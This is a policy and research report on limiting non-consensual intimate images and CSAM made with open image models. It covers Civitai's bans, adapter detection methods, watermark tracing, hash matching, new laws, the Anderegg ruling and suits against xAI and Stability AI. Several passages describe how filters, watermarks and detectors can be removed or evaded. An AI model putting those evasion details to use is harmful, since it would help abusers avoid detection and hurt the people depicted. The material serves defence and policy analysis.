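Developers could also add a ready-made filter such as hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02*, a small classifier on Hugging Face that flags image-editing prompts meant to undress or sexualize someone. At one setting, it caught 60 of 70 such prompts in a test and wrongly flagged 9 of 910 harmless ones. It missed 30% of prompts with disguised wording, and it works only in English, whereas AI Forensics received requests in 33 languages. hfmlsoc recommends using it as one signal for human reviewers and advises against using it alone to block requests.

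### Civitai's bans and what followed

Civitai has long hosted large amounts of lawful adult material. Its ratings measure how explicit a picture is, but they don't indicate whether the person in it is real or agreed to the picture.

Models of real people were also common. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 files on Civitai, or 15%, were adapters for imitating real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 such models, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women.

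Civitai also ran a market in which users offered payment for pictures or add-ons. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Nearly half were for adult content. Real people were the subject of 323 requests, of which 289 were for women and only 24 were openly sexual. More may have had a sexual purpose, because a buyer can order an innocent-looking add-on for generating an actress's likeness and use it to make sexual pictures at home.

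Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site when they wrote their paper. The site also used a notice that allowed only non-sexual pictures of real people. The notice appeared on only 58% of the sexual requests, where it mattered most, compared with 86% of the non-sexual ones.

On April 23, 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules, and in May it extended its ban on depicting real people to the whole site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban on models of real people to pressure from payment processors. Payment processors have leverage over Civitai because it sells users the virtual currency they spend on the site. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the decision, saying that all 35,000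 models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues would be removed.

By the time of the ban, people had downloaded the banned models more than 400 times each on average. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* points out that the ban could not remove copies on users' own machines or in private channels. Users also uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If the counts cover the same models, about one in seven reappeared there.

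Wang and colleagues measured what happened to a broader group. They searched eight sites for terms such as "NSFW" and "weapon" and kept 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one host restricts. They call all of them harmful, but the group includes a lot of lawful adult content and an early model for drawing Pokémon. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person.

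The largest spike in new listings came in April 2025, when 62% of them were on the archive site. Most of those archive listings came from Civitai on April 24, the day after the rule change. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers published. But every model they found on the archive was a mirror of one listed elsewhere, and a one-day burst looks more like bulk copying by archivists than thousands of developers each deciding to move.

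On Civitai itself, the number of new models in the group barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the stricter rules failed, because the figures mix permitted adult models with forbidden ones and probably leave out models Civitai had deleted before the researchers collected their data.

The original hosts had banned about 12% of the models, but these were still available through the archive. Many of the archive's download links lead to files on other hosts. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 such files to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could therefore cut off these copies by acting against a few hundred accounts, at least until someone uploads them elsewhere. Finding the files by keyword would be difficult, because four fifths of their repositories had no description or an empty one.

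### Examining an add-on without making pictures

Descriptions are generally unreliable because uploaders can write whatever they like. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 63,288 adapters on a large hosting platform and found that only 21% came with a detailed record of their training.

A host could test each adapter by attaching it to its base model and generating pictures. This would be expensive but legal when checking for content such as fake photographs of a landmark on fire. Generating child sexual abuse material would be illegal in the United States and many other countries, whatever the purpose.

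Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose team included researchers from MIT and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing that never produces a picture. The auditor attaches the adapter to the base model and gives it random noise without a prompt. As the model denoises it, the auditor records the activity in one or more of the network's inner layers, then averages this over all the steps and many samples of noise:

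$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\,\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, and $H^{(t)}$ is the activity at step $t$ of $T$. The decoder never runs, so the model produces no image. Adapters trained on similar subjects tend to shift the average in similar ways, so a simple classifier trained on adapters with known contents can sort new ones into ordinary, adult and CSAM.

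The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai, and on adapters made for CSAM held by organizations with legal authority. It detected every CSAM adapter, but the samples were small, so the last column shows how high the true miss rate could be at 95% confidence.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Detected | Miss rate could still be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
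| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The method wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models. For FLUX.1, the paper's text reports rates of 4.2% for ordinary adapters and 1.9% for adult ones, but a figure caption lists the adult rate as 2–4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on abuse material.

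WebWire's July 2026 announcement, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the method as "100 percent accurate" in identifying adapters made for CSAM. That figure is only the share of those adapters that the method caught. Suppose a host screens 100,000 adapters, of which 100 were made for CSAM. If the method finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the host has 1,099 flagged files, and only one in 11 is a true case. If it wrongly flags 4%, only one in 41 is. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against reading their results as near-perfect detection in practice.

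The method also checks only whether an adapter was trained directly on illegal pictures, not whether a model can produce them, so it might miss two innocent-looking adapters that produce them when combined. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested one way of disguising an adapter, which weakened a competing method based on raw weights but not Gaussian probing. They call for research on other disguises.

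Africa and colleagues' method doesn't run the model at all. In a simplified case, the adapter's correction to one layer is

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w\, a^\top$$

For an input $x$, the adapter adds $\gamma\,(a \cdot x)\,w$ to the layer's output. The vector $a$ determines when the adapter acts, $w$ determines what it adds, and $\gamma$ is its strength. Singular value decomposition recovers the direction of $w$ from the adapter file. Changing the word that activates the adapter may change $a$, but $w$ must stay much the same for the adapter to produce the same subject.

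Africa and colleagues used only harmless adapters, including 300 trained on faces of different ages. Their detector distinguished children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It made no confident errors on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects. On adapters that showed their subject only after a secret trigger word, it scored 0.96 for children and 0.83 on average.

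A detector for age can't distinguish an abusive adapter from one made for family portraits, so a host would need to combine it with other evidence. Africa and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on real CSAM adapters. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade it and withheld the details. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence from the weights and prompts, but leaves the experiments to future work.

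Despite these limits, hosts have good reason to use such screening to decide which files need a closer look. They can run it before publication, when they can still prevent the first download. If a person reviews each flagged file before the host rejects it, a false alarm only delays publication.

### How much hosts should restrict

AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to do more, and says on the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that automatically testing Spaces would substantially reduce the risk. Bouchaud and Semenzin state that they take no position against pornography, including AI-generated pornography, and object only to intimate pictures of real people made without their consent. Wang and colleagues want hosts to coordinate, since a model that one site bans can remain available on another.

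Others worry that restrictions will go too far. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that their own kind of screening could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight. Hosts already make political choices, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* reports. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *nudification* archive, accepts that governments have a legitimate interest in stopping people from digitally undressing others without consent. But he objects to a Minnesota law that counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even to consensual pictures. A host that adopted such a broad definition would also remove many lawful pictures.

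Even a rule against "adult" content would be hard to apply consistently. Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's ratings with those of an OpenAI moderation system and found that they differed on 23% of the requests. Many of the mistakes would affect artists who work with nudity or horror. Researchers would also lose material. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adult adapters to test their method, and people who study concept erasure need the original models for comparison.

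Removing adult add-ons would also achieve less than one might expect from how many there are, because users could still make much of the same content with general models. Wang and colleagues had an AI judge rate the harmfulness of pictures from specialized models and from the general models they were built on, using a five-point scale. The specialized models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own categories, and the general models averaged 3.07 on a wider set of prompts.

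The case for removing sexual models of real people and children is much stronger. Such a rule would affect a small part of what Wang and colleagues counted, and it would protect identifiable victims. The main difficulty is that a host can't tell from a file whether the person depicted consented. In four of the requests Ghosh and colleagues studied, the buyer was supposedly asking for pictures of themselves or their spouse, and nobody could check. A host could require the person depicted to confirm consent, though this would somewhat inconvenience people who make models of themselves.

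Image-editing tools don't need an add-on for a particular person, because the user supplies the photograph. Removing 35,000 likenesses from a website therefore does not protect a private individual whose picture someone uploads to an editing tool on a Hugging Face Space. The tool's developer can check each request, and Hugging Face can shut down the tool if the developer doesn't.

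## What tracing and law can enforce after download

Once a model is running on a home computer, the site it came from can't stop it from making a picture. Other people can still find the picture afterward, take it down, or punish whoever made it, posted it or supplied the tools. Someone who makes a fake photograph of a landmark on fire and never shows it to anyone escapes most of this. If they post it, a platform can delete it and investigators can try to trace it.

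### What depends on sharing

| Response | Must the picture leave the user's machine? |
|---|---|
| Finding the picture | Almost always, unless police search the machine for another reason |
| Removing it | Yes, and removal affects only the posted copies |
| Punishing someone for publishing it | Yes |
| Punishing someone for making or keeping it | Not in law, but police usually need a lead |
| Punishing someone for supplying the tool | No, but the tool itself has to come to light |

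A prosecution in Wisconsin shows how investigators can depend on a platform's report to find someone who generates images locally. In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram message to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. According to *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeals ruling from the Seventh Circuit, the message contained what looked like AI-generated CSAM and had gone to a minor's account. Investigators linked the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he had made hundreds of such images with Stable Diffusion on his own laptop, where Meta could not have detected them unless they were sent through its services.

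### A serial number inside a shared embedding

Wu and colleagues censor embeddings to try to stop users from making certain pictures. In *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) assume that users will make them anyway and try to identify whose copy of the embedding produced them.

The embedding's owner prepares many versions of it, each with a different serial number hidden in its values. The sharing platform gives each customer a different version and records who received which. If a harmful picture turns up, the platform reads the serial number from it and looks up the account.

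An earlier version of the work, Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Catch You Everything Everywhere*, explains how the number gets into the picture. One neural network, the encoder $E$, takes the original embedding $s$ and a message $m$ of eight bits, such as 01101001, and returns a slightly different embedding $E(s,m)$. Stable Diffusion 1.5, with its parameters frozen, then draws pictures with both embeddings. A second network, the decoder, sees only the finished picture and estimates the probability $p_j$ that bit $j$ of the message is a 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce

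$$L = L_{\text{msg}} + L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}} + \mu L_{\text{cst}}$$

where, for a message of $q$ bits,

$$L_{\text{msg}} = -\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[m_j \log p_j + (1-m_j)\log(1-p_j)\big]$$

$L_{\text{msg}}$ is small when the decoder reads the message correctly. $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ keeps the marked pictures similar to the unmarked ones. $L_{\text{reg}}$, the squared distance between the two embeddings, applies only early in training, to give the encoder a good starting point. $L_{\text{cst}}$ pushes different messages to shift the embedding in different directions, so that damage to the file is less likely to change the message the decoder reads.

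To train the encoder, the software has to trace each reading error back through the denoising steps that produced the picture. Tracing through all 25 steps would take too much memory, so Feng and colleagues use only the last three. In a test on a single embedding, the decoder recovered the whole message from 98% of pictures when training used three steps, but from 18% when it used one.

Feng and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, training the embedding on photographs that carried an ordinary invisible watermark. With each of the three standard watermarks they tried, the embedding learned the subject, but the resulting pictures carried no readable message. The results for their own method follow.

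| Test | Pictures from which the decoder read all eight bits |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 97.4% |
| Varied prompts | 83.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 in place of 1.5 | 87.5% |
| Seven common edits to the finished picture | 78–97% |
| Three alterations to the embedding file | 27%, 34% and 95% |

The last row is the weak point. Feng and colleagues argue that any alteration that hides the embedding's serial number must also reduce likeness to the subject. But the two alterations that worked best lowered the similarity score by only 1.3 and 2.0 points, and adding the watermark had already lowered it by about 1.7. A user who would accept the marked embedding's pictures would probably accept these too.

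The watermark held up better when someone trained a new embedding on pictures made with the marked one. In a test on one subject, the decoder read the full message from 94% of the new embedding's pictures. An embedding trained on posted pictures might therefore carry the original customer's serial number, even if the person who trained it never downloaded the original file.

### What a match proves

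A serial number identifies a copy of the embedding, and the platform's records connect that copy to an account. Someone still has to connect the account to a person, which can't be done from the records if the customer signed up with false details. Tracing also identifies the wrong person if the customer gave the file to a friend, if the file was stolen, or if someone else used the customer's posted pictures to teach a model the subject.

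The decoder can also identify the wrong copy. Eight bits allow 256 messages, and Feng and colleagues reserve the all-zero message for pictures without a watermark, which leaves 255 for customers. When all 255 are assigned, one misread bit nearly always gives another customer's number rather than an unassigned one that would reveal the mistake. With all 255 versions in circulation, the decoder also found a customer's number in 2.8% of pictures that had no watermark.

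Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pictures of a celebrity, 100 of which came from a marked embedding. At the rate for varied prompts, the decoder would identify the right customer for 84 of the 100 and might give the wrong one for the other 16. It would also find a customer's number in about 280 of the unmarked pictures, so fewer than a quarter of the matches would be correct. A match can justify looking at an account more closely, but banning or prosecuting someone on that basis alone would be reckless. Several pictures with the same number would be better evidence, if the errors don't repeat from one picture to the next.

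The number of customers is another limit. The banned models of real people on Civitai averaged more than 400 downloads each, which is too many for eight bits. Twelve bits would cover 4,095 customers, but in Feng and colleagues' test the share of fully readable pictures fell from 98% to 91%. A platform could give several customers the same number, but then a match would only narrow the search.

Tracing also requires the owner and platform to take part before the first download. Files people already have contain no serial number. Like Wu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues assume that the user can't get the original photographs and train a clean embedding from them.

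### Marks in the code and marks in the weights

Publishers of base models can mark pictures too. The official Stable Diffusion code offers several invisible watermarks, which it adds to the finished picture. A website that runs this code can mark everything it produces, but a home user can skip that step, just as they can skip the safety filter.

A publisher can instead train the mark into the weights. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work by Fernandez and colleagues that gives each user a model with a slightly different image decoder. Every picture from that decoder carries the user's mark, with no separate watermarking step to remove. The user can still replace the decoder with an unmarked one from another copy of the model, if anyone has released one.

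Retraining is the other risk to a watermark, as it was to the protection that Kang and colleagues built into a model's autoencoder. A watermark might withstand retraining better or worse than that protection did, but users would have the same access to the weights.

Both kinds of mark also have to survive later changes to the picture. Deliberate removal is harder to resist than cropping or compression, which are fairly easy to plan for. UnMarker, a removal tool that University of Waterloo researchers presented in 2025, cut detection of the most resistant watermark they attacked to 43%.

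Marks in the weights are still more useful than marks added by code, because many users never change the components of a model they download. However, a missing mark is weak evidence of where a picture came from, since the picture could be a real photograph, the output of an older model, or a fake whose mark someone removed.

### Matching known images

Large platforms find much illegal material without any help from the model that made it. They use perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from a picture's appearance. An ordinary file checksum changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash stays almost the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. If $h(x)$ is the hash of an uploaded picture and $h(y)$ the hash of a known illegal one, the platform reports a match when

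$$d\big(h(x), h(y)\big) \le k$$

where $d$ counts the bits that differ and $k$ is a tolerance. A larger $k$ catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, maintain lists of hashes of known CSAM, so a platform can search for the pictures without storing them. Matching works equally well for photographs and generated pictures, as long as someone has found the picture before. A new picture from a home computer isn't on any list, and the user can make another in seconds. To catch a new picture, a platform needs a classifier, a human moderator or a complaint. Matching is much better at stopping pictures from recirculating than at stopping new ones, though recirculation is a large part of the harm to a victim.

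American companies that learn of CSAM on their services must report it to NCMEC. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes NCMEC's complaint that many companies send large numbers of reports without enough information for police to act, because the law doesn't require them to include it. A report that leaves out the account or the internet address does little to help identify an offender.

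### Laws on tools, pictures and removal

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in regulating the tools themselves. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" CSAM. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* adds that the offence covers possessing or supplying such a generator. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. UK law already prohibits making or possessing the pictures at home, including realistic fakes. The new offence closes a gap because police could charge someone who has an adapter made for CSAM even if they find no pictures.

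The words "make or adapt" seem to fit an adapter trained on abuse material much better than a general model that someone else misuses. A publisher who releases a general model with weak safeguards hasn't obviously made it to generate such material. The offence may therefore be more useful against specialized add-ons, which Suriyakumar and colleagues' screening method is designed to find, than against base models.

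The offence also complicates safety testing, since a tester may need to possess a prohibited model. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes defences for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ministers can also permit other organizations to possess such generators for purposes such as testing what models can do. Results from these tests could eventually replace some of the indirect evidence from harmless stand-ins.

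The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but the new offence in section 72 had not started by August, when the official copy of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still labelled the section "prospective". *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) creates a separate offence for tools that make fake intimate images. Mondaq's list of prohibited acts includes making, adapting, supplying and offering these tools, but not possessing them. Both tool offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, which also describes a new duty for online services to take down intimate images within 48 hours.

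The European Union mostly regulates developers and operators. Its AI Act waives some documentation duties for developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk". A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify as open source. The exemption doesn't cover the Act's prohibited practices or its rule that generated pictures carry a machine-readable mark.

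In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add systems that create CSAM or undress identifiable people without consent to the prohibited practices. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, and businesses that use a system in this way. How the ban applies to open models depends largely on what counts as reasonable. A filter that any user can delete might be enough if regulators have ordinary users in mind, but not if they expect the safeguard to survive fine-tuning.

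In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, for which hash matching is the obvious tool. The law does not cover models, so a victim who has a fake taken off a social network cannot use the law to have the adapter that produced it taken off a model-sharing site.

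| Rule | Who is bound | Conduct covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, CSAM generators | Users, developers and suppliers | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one | Passed April 2026, not yet in force in August |
| UK, fake intimate image generators | Developers and suppliers | Making, adapting, supplying or offering one | Passed April 2026 |
| UK, intimate images | Online services | Failing to remove an image within 48 hours | Passed April 2026 |
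| EU, open general-purpose models | Developers | Lacking a copyright policy or training-data summary | From August 2, 2025 for new models |
| EU, marking of generated pictures | Providers of generation systems | Failing to add a machine-readable mark | From August 2, 2026, with extra time agreed for older systems |
| EU, CSAM and undressing systems | Providers and professional users | Supplying or using such a system | December 2, 2026 under the May agreement |
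| US, publication | Anyone who posts | Knowingly publishing intimate images without consent | From May 19, 2025 |
| US, removal | Platforms for user content | Failing to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | From May 19, 2026 |

### Private possession in the United States

UK and US law differ most on pictures kept privately at home. US prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing, and possessing obscene pictures of minors, and with sending them to a minor. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The other three charges still stand, and the government's allegations remain unproven.

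The government conceded that the pictures depict no real child, and the ruling depends on that. The full opinion, reprinted as law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), works through three decisions of the Supreme Court. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it made an exception for pictures of real children, because banning possession could shrink the market for abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-generated material that involved no real child and did not have to be obscene. "Obscene" is a narrow legal category: among other things, the material must be patently offensive and lack serious value. The resulting rules for private possession are:

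| | Obscene | Not obscene |
|---|---|---|
| Depicts a real child | The state can punish possession | The state can punish possession |
| Depicts no real child | Protected at home, according to the Seventh Circuit | Protected |

Prosecutors argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion and his computer had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. Prosecutors also argued that offenders could use generated pictures to groom children, that the pictures could normalize abuse, that banning them would reduce the market for real abuse material, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that real pictures are genuine. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these four arguments in 2002.

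The last argument has become much stronger since then, because image models can now produce photorealistic pictures. The Seventh Circuit judges admitted to "some misgivings" but said that only the Supreme Court could change its own precedents. The Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such material and child abuse. The Seventh Circuit found that prosecutors had only repeated the old arguments, and its own review of the research was inconclusive.

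Two of the three judges raised a concern that prosecutors had not: demand for generated pictures might create demand for real ones to train on, since researchers have found CSAM in a major training dataset. *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) goes further and argues that generating this material necessarily uses real children, because a dataset behind Stable Diffusion contained more than 3,000 suspected abuse pictures. This is a serious objection to how developers collect data, but it is less convincing as a claim about every generated picture, since models can combine concepts they learned separately, and a model trained on clean data might produce similar output. The two judges said that the record in Anderegg's case was too thin to settle the matter.

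Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court should clarify the law. Until it does, the ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The ruling doesn't give anyone a right to send such pictures to others. It also leaves open whether the government may punish someone for generating them at home, because the production charge was not part of the appeal. Altered photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court treated as a separate matter in 2002, aren't covered either, so the ruling doesn't protect someone who feeds a classmate's photograph into an image-editing model.

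### The lawsuit against Stability AI

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over such altered photographs in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California on March 16. Two more plaintiffs joined in July, and the amended complaint added Stability AI as a defendant. All five say that people they or their families knew turned ordinary photographs of them as minors into CSAM.

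The claims against xAI concern a hosted service. The complaint alleges that one plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single childhood photograph. It says the company sent NCMEC only one report about her, which omitted the generated pictures and the internet address, and didn't respond when investigators asked for the address. If this is true, xAI could intercept requests and identify the user, but used that ability badly. The company, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

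Stability AI had no such power over the pictures at issue. The amended complaint alleges that an app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools" to make the pictures of the three Tennessee plaintiffs. The claims therefore concern what the company did before release. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, the company trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM. The firm says the company then released a version with stronger restrictions, found that fewer people wanted it, and removed the restrictions from the next one. The plaintiffs seek damages and better safeguards. They are suing under a federal law for victims of child sexual exploitation, a federal trafficking law and state law, and their state claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

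Stability AI told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety isn't a priority is wrong. None of the plaintiffs' claims is a court finding, but other sources support parts of the history. Michigan Public cites a 2022 news report that the company filtered sexual content from Stable Diffusion 2's training data and that some users objected. It also cites a research paper's findings that this version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. But people who wanted sexual pictures had a reason to avoid the filtered version, so that proportion partly reflects who chose each model and can't show how much the filter itself prevented.

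### Should developers be liable for released weights?

The argument for liability starts with the choices that only the developer can make, such as removing abuse material from the training set before release. If the plaintiffs are right about Stable Diffusion, the company also lost business by releasing a safer version. A developer that doesn't have to pay for the harm caused by misuse has little reason to accept lower sales to protect people who aren't its customers. Damages would give it a reason, and could also compensate victims when the person who made the pictures has no money or can't be found.

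Model developers can answer that other people made decisions between the release and the harm. Someone built the phone app, chose which model to run and decided whether to check requests, and another person uploaded the photograph. In the Anderegg case, the government alleges that the defendant added components to Stable Diffusion that gave it new abilities. If developers were held responsible for every modification, they would be liable for software they never saw, and their safest response would be to stop publishing weights, even for researchers.

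Causation may be the hardest question for a court. The plaintiffs have to show that the missing safeguard led to the pictures, and Stability AI could argue that a determined user would have got around it anyway, by fine-tuning the model or running an older one.

That defence is weaker when the user isn't determined. A teenager with a phone app probably doesn't fine-tune or compare models, and uses whatever model the app's operator chose. If the operator used the published weights unchanged, the developer's choices about training data could have made a difference. If the operator deliberately picked or built a model without restrictions, most of the responsibility shifts to the operator, who could also have checked every photograph and request. The complaint's proposed class covers people harmed through any app built on Stability AI's models, so the strength of the defence may differ between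 apps.

A negligence rule would fit these differences better than automatic liability for every misuse. Liability would depend on what the developer knew at release and which precautions were practical. Developers would find it hard to defend training on a dataset known to contain CSAM, whatever users did later, but much easier to defend failing to prevent every possible fine-tune, because no published method can prevent them all.
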